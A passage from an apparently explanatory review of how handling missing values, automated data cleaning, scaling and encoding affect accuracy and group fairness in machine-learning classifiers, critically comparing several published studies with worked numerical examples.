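Arif Khan and colleagues advise "Do not drop your nulls!" and call deletion the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability. Their results support this for accuracy but offer little support for fairness. Deletion lowered F1 by as much as 0.1 on the small diabetes dataset. However, they report that deletion could improve fairness on the bank data when values were missing at random or missing not at random, because the deleted rows belonged to disadvantaged people who had withheld unfavourable information. They also correlated the use of each technique with a fairness score, defined as 1 minus the absolute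 gap in true positive rate. The correlation for deletion was practically zero, between −0.02 and 0.03, under every missingness mechanism.

None of the 15 techniques had an absolute correlation above 0.03 when a single mechanism produced the missing values, while one classifier, a deep learning model, reached about 0.2. These correlations pool all the datasets, so a technique that helps on one dataset and harms on another can also have a correlation near zero. Still, they suggest that developers who want to narrow a gap should look at the classifier as well as the imputer.

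More accurate imputation doesn't reliably improve fairness either. On German Credit with mixed missingness mechanisms, five techniques ranged from reconstructing the unprivileged group's values much better than the privileged group's to much worse, but all five led to a gap of about −0.02 in true positive rate. On the diabetes data, four techniques that reconstructed both groups' values about equally well led to gaps between 0.04 and 0.12. Methods that needed more computation often brought little benefit. On the largest dataset, filling in medians and most common values took under a second to fit, while the slowest method took 29 hours, and simple methods remained competitive in accuracy.

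### A study that favours deletion

Bhatti and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about deletion. They used German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, and set missingness at 50%, much higher than in most earlier studies, to make any effects easier to detect. The missing values were in columns that predict the outcome well: checking account status and credit history in German Credit, capital gain in Adult, and age and the risk category in COMPAS.

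The study compared deleting incomplete rows with three ways of filling in missing values. Mode imputation uses the most common value, regression imputation predicts the value from complete columns, and k-nearest-neighbour imputation copies or averages the values of the most similar people. The study trained four types of classifier on each version of the data, repeated the process 20 to 100 times depending on the dataset, and measured the gaps between groups in approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate.

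Deleting incomplete rows most often gave the smallest average fairness gaps, and mode or nearest-neighbour imputation most often gave the largest. How missing values were handled had a statistically significant effect in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and metric (three datasets, two attributes and three metrics). The classifier had a significant effect in 16, and the missingness mechanism in only four. Random forests tended to have the smallest gaps and logistic regression the largest. Smaller gaps came with lower accuracy on German Credit, but the other two datasets showed no clear trade-off.

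The significance counts may be too high. Random splits of one dataset share most of their rows, so the runs aren't independent, and a test that assumes they are will produce significant results too often.

Part of the disagreement with Shades-of-Null probably comes from the test data. Bhatti and colleagues always tested on complete rows, so a classifier trained on filled-in values was tested only on real ones. Deletion avoided this mismatch. In the main Shades-of-Null experiments, the test rows also had missing values.

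The two designs correspond to different situations. If only a bank's old records have gaps and every new applicant must complete the form, the result from Bhatti and colleagues is relevant, and deleting incomplete rows may be reasonable for a large dataset. If new applicants can leave blanks, the bank can't delete their rows and must fill in the blanks or use the incomplete rows in some other way.

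### When the blanks change after training

The pattern of blanks may change after a classifier is in use, for example because a bank redesigns its form or applicants learn which questions matter. Arif Khan and colleagues simulated this by using different mechanisms or rates of missingness in training and testing. They present results for random forests on the diabetes data.

Accuracy was fairly robust to missing values. With half of the training values missing, most imputation methods lost about 5% in F1 and deletion lost about 10%. Fairness was far more sensitive, and its changes followed no consistent pattern. With 30% of test values missing, missForest preserved the original fairness gap when 30% of training values were also missing completely at random, but widened it when 10% or 50% were. When training values were instead missing at random, the gap widened if the training and test rates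 matched and stayed the same if they differed.

Arif Khan and colleagues find this concerning because the imputation method that does best in development may not keep predictions fair in use. The concern is reasonable, but the diabetes dataset leaves only about 320 people for testing, and one would also expect chance to cause erratic changes in a gap in a sample of that size.

They also measured stability, or how consistently a person gets the same prediction when the training data change slightly. They trained each classifier 50 times on random samples of the training rows. If 45 versions approve an applicant and 5 refuse her, her stability is (45 − 5)/50, or 0.8. A value of 1 means all versions agree. missForest and two of the deep learning methods matched the stability of a classifier trained on complete data. Deletion reduced stability on the diabetes data under every missingness mechanism,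 but on German Credit only when values were missing not at random. These figures are averages over everyone in the test set, so they don't show whether predictions are less stable for one group than for another.

### Why group means can backfire

In the invented bank, filling in missing incomes with group means was more accurate for the unprivileged group because its missing incomes were similar to its known ones. Many researchers use group means for this reason. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) prove in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that using group means can make the data worse for the group it is meant to help.

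When a single number replaces all of a group's missing values, the average squared error is

(fill value − mean of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

The variance is the same for any fill value, so the better choice is whichever is closer to the mean of the missing values. In the invented example, the group mean is 30,000 and the overall mean is 46,500, so the overall mean is better if the missing values average more than about 38,300. If the higher earners in the unprivileged group had withheld their incomes, and the 40 missing values averaged 42,000, the overall mean would be off by 4,500 and the group mean by 12,000.

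Nobody can tell from the table which case applies, because the mean of the missing values is unknown. Jeanselme and colleagues therefore call the choice of imputation method under-determined. A second theorem gives conditions under which imputing with group means also widens the difference in reconstruction error between the groups.

One study describes three ways medical care produces missing values. Some groups have less access to tests. Guidelines based on one group's symptoms may fail to trigger tests for another, as when women with heart failure report fatigue instead of chest pain. Doctors may also order or record a test only when they expect a particular result, which makes the values missing not at random. In simulations with 100,000 majority patients and 1,000 from a marginalised group, the method of handling missing values that left the smallest gap in predictive performance between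 the groups was different in each of these three cases. Overall performance hardly changed, since the smaller group made up only about 1% of the patients.

A similar problem appeared in real hospital records. Jeanselme and colleagues used laboratory tests from 36,296 intensive care patients in MIMIC III, a public American dataset, to predict who would die within about a week. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk score than one who survives. Filling in missing test results with overall means gave an AUC of 0.745, and using separate means for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744.

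Jeanselme and colleagues assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and measured how often each model left out patients who died. Among patients who died, the model that filled in missing values with group means left out Black patients more often than others, while the model that used overall means left them out less often. Someone choosing by AUC would have had no reason to prefer either model. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the test patients, so they don't show how much the gaps would change if the models were trained on other patients.

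### What imputation discards

A blank can be informative. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, give the example of surveys on drinking, where people with alcoholism are more likely to skip questions because of stigma. Some blanks also have no true value to fill in. A patient who hasn't been ill should skip the question about how quickly they received care, and an imputed answer would be meaningless.

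Feng and colleagues prove a limit on "impute-then-classify", the usual practice of filling in the blanks and then training on the result. In an invented example with 100 applicants, 40 answer "yes" to a question and repay, 40 answer "no" and repay, and 20 leave it blank and default. A classifier that can see the blanks is always right. If an imputer changes the blanks to "yes", 40 of the 60 applicants with that answer repay, so the best rule is to approve everyone, which is right 80% of the time. Changing the blanks to "no", or to a mixture of both, does no better.

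The theorem generalises this. For any number a below 1/3, there is a data distribution with a single column for which imputation lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least a, under a limit on the equalized odds difference. In the example, a is 0.2. The loss does not depend on the imputation method, the classifier or the amount of data. In these distributions, the mutual information between the blanks and the label, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is

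g(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

so the loss grows as the blanks become more informative.

The theorem shows only that such distributions exist, so it may not apply to a given dataset. If knowing which values are missing doesn't help predict the label, imputation loses no useful information by hiding it. The theorem also concerns lost accuracy at a given level of fairness, so it doesn't imply that ordinary imputation widens the gap between groups.

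### When a missingness indicator helps

One remedy is a missingness indicator, an extra column that holds 1 where a value was missing and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies income by a weight w, and the developer fills blanks with 0 and adds an indicator, which gets weight b. A person with a known income x gets wx points, and a person with a blank gets b points, the same as if the blank had been filled with b/w. Training in effect sets the fill value to whatever best predicts the label, whether or not it is close to the true income.

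Feng and colleagues tested missing-value indicators together with bias-reduction methods. On COMPAS and a reconstructed version of Adult, the indicators made little difference when values were missing completely at random or at random. When values were missing not at random, the indicators clearly improved the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, mostly by raising accuracy. In Jeanselme and colleagues' hospital data, adding indicators to a more elaborate imputation method raised the AUC from about 0.74 to 0.79. The missing values in that data were informative, since patients who died had more test orders than survivors but fewer different tests.

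Higher overall accuracy did not benefit all groups equally. In the same data, Jeanselme and colleagues found that the method with indicators and group information had the smallest AUC gap of all the methods between Black patients and others, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients.

A missing-value indicator can also act as a stand-in for group membership. In the invented bank, 20% of all applicants but 50% of those with a missing income are unprivileged. Feng and colleagues give a real example from a survey of American high school students, in which 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from underrepresented minorities did not report their second caregiver's education.

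Such an indicator can look useful even if missing income is unrelated to repayment within each group. Suppose that 90% of the bank's privileged applicants and 70% of its unprivileged applicants repay, whether or not their income is missing. Of the 80 applicants with missing income, 80% repay, compared with 86.5% of everyone else. A classifier without a group column may then lower the scores of applicants with missing income, who make up 20% of the unprivileged group but only 5% of the privileged group. If the bank has group labels, it could detect the problem by comparing repayment with and without missing income inside each group.

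In simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues, whether adding missingness indicators helped or harmed a marginalised group depended on why values were missing. Indicators worsened predictions for the group in an extreme case where only its members had missing values, and those values were missing at random within the group. Indicators helped when doctors' expectations determined which values were missing.

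When a model uses indicators, applicants may also hide a value if it would count against them more than a blank would, Feng and colleagues warn. If enough applicants do this, a blank no longer means what it did in the training data.

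## Does automated data cleaning make predictions less fair?

Automated cleaning often changes how fair predictions are, but whether it widens or narrows the gap between groups depends on the type of error, the fairness metric and the groups compared. The software flags entries that look wrong and replaces them, usually without anyone checking each one. Blank cells are easy to find, but flagging false incomes or repayment records involves guesswork because a table rarely shows which ones are false.

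Much of the evidence comes from *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024), which used five public datasets without adding artificial errors. Two of them, Adult and Folk, are census datasets with the same prediction task. Folk is newer and covers California.

| Dataset | Rows | Compared by | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
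| Adult | 48,844 | sex; race | white men and Black women |
| Folk | 378,817 | sex; race | white men and Black women |
| Credit | 150,000 | age | none |
| German Credit | 1,000 | age | men over 25 and women under 25 |
| Heart | 70,000 | sex | men over 45 and women under 45 |

### Finding and repairing suspected errors

The study tested six repairs for missing values. Each filled numerical columns with the mean, median or most common value, and text columns with the most common value or a constant "dummy" value.

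The study tried three rules for detecting outliers. The standard deviation rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the column's mean. The interquartile rule takes the range covered by the middle half of the column's values and flags any value that falls outside it by more than 1.5 times its width. An isolation forest flags whole rows that random splits quickly separate from the rest of the data, here about 1% of all rows. The study then replaced outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value, which gives nine combinations of detection rule and replacement.

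These rules can flag correct values. Suppose the middle half of a bank's applicants work 40 to 45 hours a week. The interquartile rule flags any value below 32.5 or above 52.5 hours, including 20. If 30% of women and 10% of men work 20 hours, replacing those values with a median of 40 makes a larger share of women than men falsely appear to work full time. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, the standard deviation rule would flag only values below 4 or above 76.

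To correct wrong labels, the study used cleanlab, a library based on confident learning, and flipped every label it flagged. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes confident learning. A model estimates how probable each person's recorded label is, and the method then estimates how many labels are wrong and selects the least probable ones. For example, it would probably flag a borrower recorded as "bad" if the model gave them a 95% chance of being "good".

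Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. That assumption fails if clerks wrongly record defaults more often for one group than for another with the same repayment history. The method can also flag correct labels as errors, for example when a borrower repaid but similar people usually default.

### The uncleaned baseline

The baseline kept suspected outliers and label errors. It deleted rows with missing values from the training data and filled missing values in the test data with means and dummy values. A finding that missing-value repair worsened fairness therefore means that repair produced less fair predictions than row deletion. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the dummy value never appeared in the baseline classifier's training data.

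In the other experiments, the study removed incomplete rows before looking for outliers or label errors. It repaired outliers in both training and test data but never flipped test labels.

Each run drew up to 15,000 rows, split them into training and test sets, and trained five models with different random seeds. Twenty runs per configuration gave 100 models. The classifiers were logistic regression, nearest neighbours and gradient-boosted trees. The total of 26,400 models matches 100 models for each of 222 cleaned configurations and 42 baselines.

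Guha and colleagues compared the 100 scores with the baseline scores using paired t-tests, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. They classed each configuration's effect on accuracy and fairness as better, worse or insignificant.

### Do errors fall more on unprivileged groups?

In these datasets, missing values were more common in the unprivileged group in four of the six comparisons by a single attribute and two of the three comparisons of combined groups. Outliers showed no consistent pattern, and the number of people flagged depended strongly on the choice of rule. Suspected label errors were more common in the privileged group in most comparisons.

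However, flagged entries aren't necessarily errors. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), which studies software that flags risky people, separates a group's flag rate from its base rate, the share who are truly risky. The same distinction matters for cleaning, where the base rate is the share of entries that are wrong. Suppose a rule flags 10% of each group's entries, but 5% of the privileged group's entries and 15% of the unprivileged group's are wrong. Then at least half of the privileged group's flags are false alarms, and the rule misses at least a third of the unprivileged group's errors.

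Guha and colleagues suspect that their detectors mainly find the kinds of errors that affect the majority, but they can't test this because nobody knows the true values. There is also reason to expect false alarms in small groups, since outlier detectors look for rare cases, as *FairOD* (2020) points out. The paper found that a group's outlier scores rose as the group became smaller relative to the other.

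*Picket* (2020) measured how many clean records remained after filtering in the Adult dataset and a marketing dataset. Its own filter kept similar shares of majority and minority groups, with a difference of less than five percentage points for most sensitive attributes. Some other filters kept a larger share of the majority group's clean records for certain attributes.

### Effects by type of repair

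The table shows how often each repair made fairness significantly worse or better. The remaining results were not significant. The study calls demographic parity "statistical parity".

| Repair | Metric | Single attribute: worse | Better | Combined groups: worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Equal opportunity | 37.0% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| Missing values | Predictive parity | 22.2% | 30.6% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
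| Missing values | Statistical parity | 36.1% | 24.1% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| Outliers | Equal opportunity | 48.7% | 3.7% | 33.3% | 0.9% |
| Outliers | Predictive parity | 23.8% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 21.3% |
| Label errors | Equal opportunity | 4.8% | 81.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Label errors | Predictive parity | 47.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Outlier repair performed worst, lowering accuracy in 47.6% of configurations and raising it in 22.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that cleaning is unlikely to worsen accuracy. Repairing outliers only when it raised accuracy would not have protected the unprivileged group. In the 42 single-attribute configurations where outlier repair raised accuracy, it worsened equal opportunity in 28 and improved it in none, according to the accepted manuscript by Guha and colleagues. The interquartile rule harmed fairness most often, probably because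 it wrongly flagged so many records.

Repairing missing values improved accuracy in 43.5% of cases and reduced it in 13.0%. For text columns, filling missing entries with a dummy value improved fairness more often than the alternatives did. Guha and colleagues suggest that the dummy value lets the classifier distinguish missing entries from recorded ones, much as a missingness indicator does. In the Folk dataset, for example, people under 18 have no recorded occupation because the question doesn't apply to them.

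Label repair raised accuracy in 61.9% of configurations and lowered it in 23.8%. It usually improved equal opportunity but worsened statistical parity more than 75% of the time. Repair flips labels, which changes the share of favourable labels in each group, so a large effect on approval rates isn't surprising.

The study's main conclusion, that cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it, depends heavily on outlier repair. Across equal opportunity and predictive parity, fairness worsened in 212 of the 636 single-attribute results and improved in 108. Of the 636, 378 were from outlier repair, largely because it had nine variants while label repair had one. Without those 378, 75 results were worse and 73 better. Worse results outnumber better ones again when statistical parity is included, but "cleaning" seems too broad a category for a general verdict.

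### Combined groups

A Black woman can face disadvantages that don't show up when a study compares only men with women or white people with everyone else. Guha and colleagues therefore also compared people privileged on two attributes with people unprivileged on both. Missing-value repair looked better for fairness in this comparison than in the single-attribute ones, while label repair had stronger effects, both good and bad.

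For missing values, the change in equal opportunity is smaller than it sounds, since 15 configurations improved and 12 worsened. The comparison also covers different people, because it leaves out the whole Credit dataset and everyone privileged on only one attribute, such as white women. The 100% improvement from label repair is based on 12 configurations (four datasets with three classifiers each).

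Combined groups can also be very small. In one German Credit run reported in the manuscript, the test set has 300 borrowers, but only 41 are women under 25. Fifteen of those women have the positive label, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by nearly seven percentage points.

In the same printout, the positive label appears to mean "bad risk", although the study states that it is always the desirable outcome. Only 86 of the 300 borrowers have that label, whereas 70% of borrowers in German Credit are good risks. If the label does mean "bad risk", equal opportunity compares how reliably the classifier identifies bad risks in each group, and an "improvement" doesn't mean fairer access to loans for people who would repay.

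### When precision and recall move in opposite directions

Missing-value repair tended to improve predictive parity (precision) and worsen equal opportunity (recall, or the true positive rate). Guha and colleagues interpret this in terms of who gets approved. In the manuscript, they infer that the classifier selects similar proportions of both groups. In the published version, they instead say that parity in true positive rates improves while parity in false negative rates worsens. That is impossible, because the two rates add up to 1 in each group.

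The manuscript concludes that the classifier becomes more conservative after label repair, but the published version concludes that it becomes less conservative. Both report the same percentages for precision and recall.

Those percentages can't settle the matter. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

approval rate = p × true positive rate / precision

so the approval gap depends on the actual rates in both groups as well as on the gaps in precision and recall. Take the 200 invented applicants from the first section and two possible repairs. The brackets show how many of the approved people are qualified.

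| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, privileged | 60 (45) | 60 (45) | 28 (21) |
| Approved, unprivileged | 44 (32) | 40 (30) | 16 (12) |
| Gap in precision | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| EOD | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| SPD | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Both repairs improve predictive parity and worsen equal opportunity, but repair A widens the approval gap and repair B narrows it. The statistical parity results in the published version are therefore better evidence about approvals than inferences from predictive parity and equal opportunity.

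It's also unclear how often the two metrics moved in opposite directions in the same configuration. Missing-value repair improved predictive parity in 33 of 108 configurations and worsened equal opportunity in 40, but these could be different configurations. Label repair worsened predictive parity in 10 of 21 configurations and improved equal opportunity in 17, so it must have done both in at least six.

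### Better or worse, but by how much?

Counting results as better or worse doesn't show how large the effects are. Suppose five configurations each widen a gap by half a percentage point and one narrows it by ten points. Five of the six results are worse, but the gap narrows by 1.25 points on average.

If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of two percentage points across the 100 paired scores, an average change of about 0.4 points is significant before correcting for multiple tests. In a small dataset with noisier results, a much larger change may not be significant. The results also aren't independent, as in the study by Bhatti and colleagues, and here each set of five models also shares the same split.

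Without effect sizes, these results are hard to compare with the Shades-of-Null evaluation, in which deletion had almost no correlation with fairness. Guha and colleagues found that imputation widened the gap more often than deletion did, but the increases could still be too small to matter in practice.

### Could a developer have avoided the harm?

Guha and colleagues also asked whether a suitable technique existed for each combination of dataset, sensitive attribute, error type and fairness metric. The manuscript covers two fairness metrics, and the published version adds statistical parity. The third source is the study's first version, in which they reported the same number of models.

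| | First version | Manuscript | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Some technique didn't worsen fairness | 38 | 37 | 53 |
| Some technique improved fairness | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Some technique improved fairness and accuracy | 15 | 17 | 17 |

These results are encouraging, but finding one harmless technique isn't a demanding test, because each outlier case had nine combinations of detector and repair, tried with three classifiers. A developer also has to pick the technique before seeing the final test results, a problem that a later section discusses.

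Other results changed much more between versions. In the first version, label repair improved accuracy in 90.5% of configurations and never lowered it. Outlier repair lowered accuracy in 22.2%, less than half the later figure. Logistic regression had the smallest share of configurations with worsened fairness in the first version but the largest in the manuscript, so the study is little help in choosing a classifier.

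A software bug may explain some of this. The later versions report that CleanML, the benchmark the study builds on, sometimes randomly matched the names of cleaning techniques to the wrong results. Guha and colleagues fixed the bug and ran the whole study twice, and the two runs gave identical results. This is good evidence that the corrected code is reproducible, though it isn't an independent replication.

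### Repairing labels when the errors are known

To find out whether label repair removes discrimination, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) treated the original labels of several standard datasets as correct and added errors that depended on group membership. In one version, they gave members of one group the positive label with a chosen probability. In the other, they also gave everyone else the negative label with the same probability. They then applied six correction methods and trained logistic regression on the corrected data.

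Ordering-based correction restored the most labels but barely changed fairness compared with training on the corrupted labels. A count of restored labels doesn't show whose labels are still wrong. If a method restores 95% of labels but the remaining errors all favour one group, the classifier can still learn the bias.

Clustering-based correction restored fewer labels but reduced discrimination the most, and it clearly lowered predictive performance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that groups can have similar false positive rates because both rates are high. A hybrid method gave the best compromise between reducing discrimination and preserving predictive performance. The sensitive attributes in these datasets were arbitrary, so the experiment shows how the methods handle group-dependent errors but not how common such errors are in real records.

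Label errors can affect groups differently even when they are equally common in each group. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) examined calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. With the same level of label error, the percentage change in calibration error was about 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority.

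Wrong test labels make the benefits of repair harder to see, because correct predictions count as errors wherever the test label is wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why removing or flipping suspected labels didn't improve its model. The other is that all three of its detectors agreed on fewer than 1% of the apps. Guha and colleagues also left test labels unchanged, so they measured agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

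### Newer evidence and a contrary case

Recent studies of data cleaning often don't measure gaps between groups. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) planted systematic errors in an employee dataset and found that the AUC fell below 0.45, worse than guessing, with every cleaning technique tested. This shows that cleaning can fail when errors follow a pattern, but not which group would suffer.

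A study of Italian hospital data seems to contradict Guha and colleagues. Rispoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fairness with FanFAIR*, prepared COVID patients' records to predict who would die. Their software, FanFAIR, scored the fairness of the raw data at 75.9%. The score rose to 82.3% after cleaning and 84.3% after variable selection. The share of deaths that a random forest correctly predicted also rose, from 23.6% to 40.9%.

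But FanFAIR scores the dataset, not the predictions. Its score combines features such as the balance of outcomes, the frequency of blanks and outliers, legal compliance and the correlation between sensitive attributes and the outcome, so removing columns that are mostly blank can raise the score directly. The overall score improved during cleaning even though the correlation between age and death rose from 32% to 35%. Rispoli and colleagues didn't compare predictions for women and men or for different age groups, so their result doesn't show whether cleaning widened the gaps between these groups, narrowed them or left them unchanged.

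Cleaning by hand may not be a neutral alternative. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) found that several cognitive biases systematically influenced people's cleaning decisions, regardless of their role or seniority. It warns that people may remove valid but unusual records, as the outlier rules do with part-time workers' records in the invented bank.

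## When do scaling, encoding and binning change fairness?

Scaling can change fairness when the classifier is sensitive to the size of the numbers in a column, as nearest neighbours and regularised regression are. Standard scaling should make no difference to decision trees, because they aren't sensitive to size. Encoding and binning can affect all three types of classifier.

| Classifier | Standard scaling | Integer labels instead of one-hot | Binning |
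|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | leaves splits unchanged | changes which categories one split can separate | removes possible splits |
| Nearest neighbours | changes distances | puts some categories further apart than others | makes people in a bin identical on that column |
| Regularised regression | changes how much each coefficient shrinks | makes scores rise or fall in the order of the labels | removes differences within a bin |

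A decision tree splits people at thresholds, such as an income of 40,000. If the mean income is 46,000 and the standard deviation is 15,000, standard scaling turns that threshold into −0.4, and the same people fall on each side of it. This also holds for random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, and for any scaler that subtracts one number from a column and divides by another.

Two other transformations can affect trees. A quantile transformer keeps the order of the values but changes the gaps between them. Trees usually place a threshold halfway between two training values, so a test applicant who falls between those values may end up on the other side of the threshold after the transformation. Row normalisation divides each person's row by its overall size. If age and income are the only columns, an applicant aged 25 who earns 30,000 becomes identical to one aged 50 who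 earns 60,000, and no tree can separate them.

### How scaling changes the nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an applicant the outcome of the most similar past applicants. Suppose the bank uses only the nearest one, and the new applicant is 25 and earns 30,000.

| Past applicant | Outcome | Distance, unscaled | Distance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26, earns 33,000 | rejected | 3,000 | 0.22 |
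| Aged 60, earns 30,500 | approved | 501 | 2.92 |

Without scaling, the distance to the 60-year-old is √(35² + 500²), or about 501, so the bank approves the loan. A difference of 35 years counts no more than a difference of 35 in income. Dividing age by its standard deviation of 12 and income by 15,000 gives

√((1/12)² + (3,000/15,000)²) ≈ 0.22 for the 26-year-old

√((35/12)² + (500/15,000)²) ≈ 2.92 for the 60-year-old

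Scaling has made age matter, so the 26-year-old is now nearer and the bank rejects the applicant. Young applicants will now more often get the outcomes of other young people, so if the bank used to reject many young people, the gap between age groups may widen. The effect on the gap between women and men is harder to predict because it depends on how age and income differ between them.

The choice of scaler also matters because min-max scaling divides by the column's range, so one extreme value can push all the others close together. If ages run from 20 to 80 and one very high earner makes incomes run from 0 to 1.5 million, an income difference of 15,000 becomes smaller after scaling than an age difference of one year. *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (de Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz, 2022) recommends against min-max scaling for data with outliers. The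 robust scaler avoids most of the problem by dividing by the range of the middle half of the values.

### How scaling changes regularised regression

Regularised regression penalises large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. A coefficient's size depends on the column's units. If the bank records income in thousands, the income coefficient has to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect on the score, so the penalty on it is larger.

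Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out what this does to columns that contain only 0s and 1s, such as those from one-hot encoding. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated columns and no noise, their formula for ridge regression (which penalises squared coefficients) implies that a column keeps this share of its true coefficient:

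n × v / (n × v + λ × s²)

Here n is the number of rows, v is the column's variance before scaling, s is the number the scaler divides by, and λ is the penalty strength. The shares below are for n = 1,000 and λ = 50.

| Column | Unscaled | Standard scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with a standard deviation of 15,000 | 100% | 95% |
| Category that covers 50% of people | 83% | 95% |
| Category that covers 2% of people | 28% | 95% |

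Min-max scaling doesn't change the two category columns, since they already run from 0 to 1. Without standard scaling, the column for a rare job or a small ethnic group therefore has little effect on the model's predictions. That can narrow a gap if the column would have lowered the group's scores, or widen it if the column would have raised them.

With standard scaling, the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, still shrinks the rare category's coefficient by about 3.6 times as much as the common one's. Dividing by the variance removes the difference, but Larsson and Wallin show that it also makes the estimates noisier. On a dataset derived from Adult, one lasso coefficient was 0.33 with standard scaling and 0.52 when they divided each column by its largest absolute value. They study coefficients, so the consequences for group gaps are an inference from the formulas.

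### What experiments on scaling found

In one experiment, Biswas and Rajan added single stages to classifiers that had no other preprocessing. Scalers were mostly neutral because, they say, scaling doesn't change the importance of features. That is right for trees but not for nearest neighbours, as the worked example shows. Three of their five classifier types were tree-based, so the average result would look fairly neutral even if scaling had large effects on the other two. The exceptions they mention include nearest neighbours on COMPAS. Scalers also had larger effects on German Credit, possibly because of outliers.

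StandardScaler had opposite effects on fairness in two of the Kaggle pipelines, both on German Credit, one with a random forest and one with nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour effect was among the largest of any stage, and the scaler also improved performance in that pipeline. This is consistent with scaling changing who counted as a neighbour.

The random forest result is more puzzling, because a scaler that feeds directly into the forest should have zero true effect. However, a forest picks rows and columns at random for each tree, so two forests trained on the same table with different random seeds make slightly different predictions. These differences would show up in a comparison with and without the scaler.

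The scaler could also have had a real effect, because this pipeline includes PCA. On unscaled data, a loan amount in the thousands of marks would dominate the columns that PCA creates. If the scaler came before PCA, it changed the columns that the forest received. If it came after, it only rescaled the finished components, and seed noise is the likely explanation. The published list of stages doesn't establish the order, because it puts the label encoder last even though PCA can't process text. Fixing the forest's seed in both versions of the pipeline would test this, since a scaler placed after PCA should then leave the predictions the same, apart from rounding.

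Another of Biswas and Rajan's results suggests that such noise can be large. They applied scalers to undersampled German Credit data before training XGBoost, a boosted-tree classifier. Four of the scalers only subtract and divide, so they should have left the splits unchanged, but their reported effects on SPD ranged from −0.036 to +0.051. Most of this variation must come from chance or some other difference between the runs.

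*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019), a different project from the 2025 benchmark of the same name, compared scaled and unscaled data in 216 experiments with fixed seeds, some of which also used bias-reduction methods. The data covered 118 firefighters who were up for promotion, with race as the sensitive attribute. For decision trees, accuracy and the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups overlapped with and without scaling. Logistic regression often failed on unscaled data, with an accuracy below 50%. It was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps and can work badly when columns have very different scales. A change in fairness is hard to interpret when one of the two classifiers hasn't learned the task.

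In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) varied nine choices, including scaling, across 61,440 pipelines. They predicted public health insurance coverage from American census data and measured fairness as the equalized odds difference between racial groups. Scaling appeared among the ten most important effects only in combination with the classifier and the binning of income, and that combination explained 0.6% of the variation in fairness. The dependence on the classifier makes sense, because trees and regression respond very differently to scaling. In González Zelaya's thesis, the choice of scaler had a detectable effect on fairness, but the only classifier was logistic regression.

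Larger comparisons of scalers have measured predictive performance without comparing groups of people. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 scalers with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. Random forests and boosted trees performed about equally well with any scaler, while the performance of logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks depended heavily on the scaler. De Amorim and colleagues tested five scalers with 20 classifiers on 82 datasets and found that a poorly chosen scaler could give worse performance than no scaling. The choice mattered more when one class was much rarer than the other. These results indicate where to look for changes in fairness, but they don't show that fairness changes, because accuracy can change by the same amount in both groups.

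### One-hot, integer and target encoding

One-hot encoding would split the bank's housing column into three columns, one per category. Integer encoding would keep a single column and number the categories, here in alphabetical order: free = 0, own = 1 and rent = 2. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its members in the training data, so if 90% of owners repaid, "own" becomes 0.9.

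Integer labels impose an order that the categories may not have. Suppose housing status is coded with consecutive integers, with owners between renters and people with free housing. A nearest-neighbour classifier then treats renters as twice as far from people with free housing as from owners, whereas one-hot encoding makes all three groups equally far apart. In a linear model, the integer labels force the score for owners to lie exactly halfway between the scores for the other two groups.

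Suppose 90% of owners repay, compared with 40% of renters and 40% of people with free housing, and that renters and people with free housing are equally common. The privileged and unprivileged groups are the same size, and 50% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group own their homes. With one-hot encoding, a model that uses only this column approves owners and refuses everyone else, so SPD is −0.20. With the integer labels, the best-fitting straight line is flat, because the categories on either side of "own" have the same repayment rate. Everyone gets a score of 0.60, the overall repayment rate, and the bank approves them all. SPD is now 0, but only because the model can no longer use the housing information. In other data, a false order could widen the gap instead.

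A tree can still separate categories that have been given a false order. If owners are coded as 1, it can isolate them with two splits, one on each side of 1. But it needs more splits when useful categories are scattered through a long list, and a depth limit may prevent it from making them.

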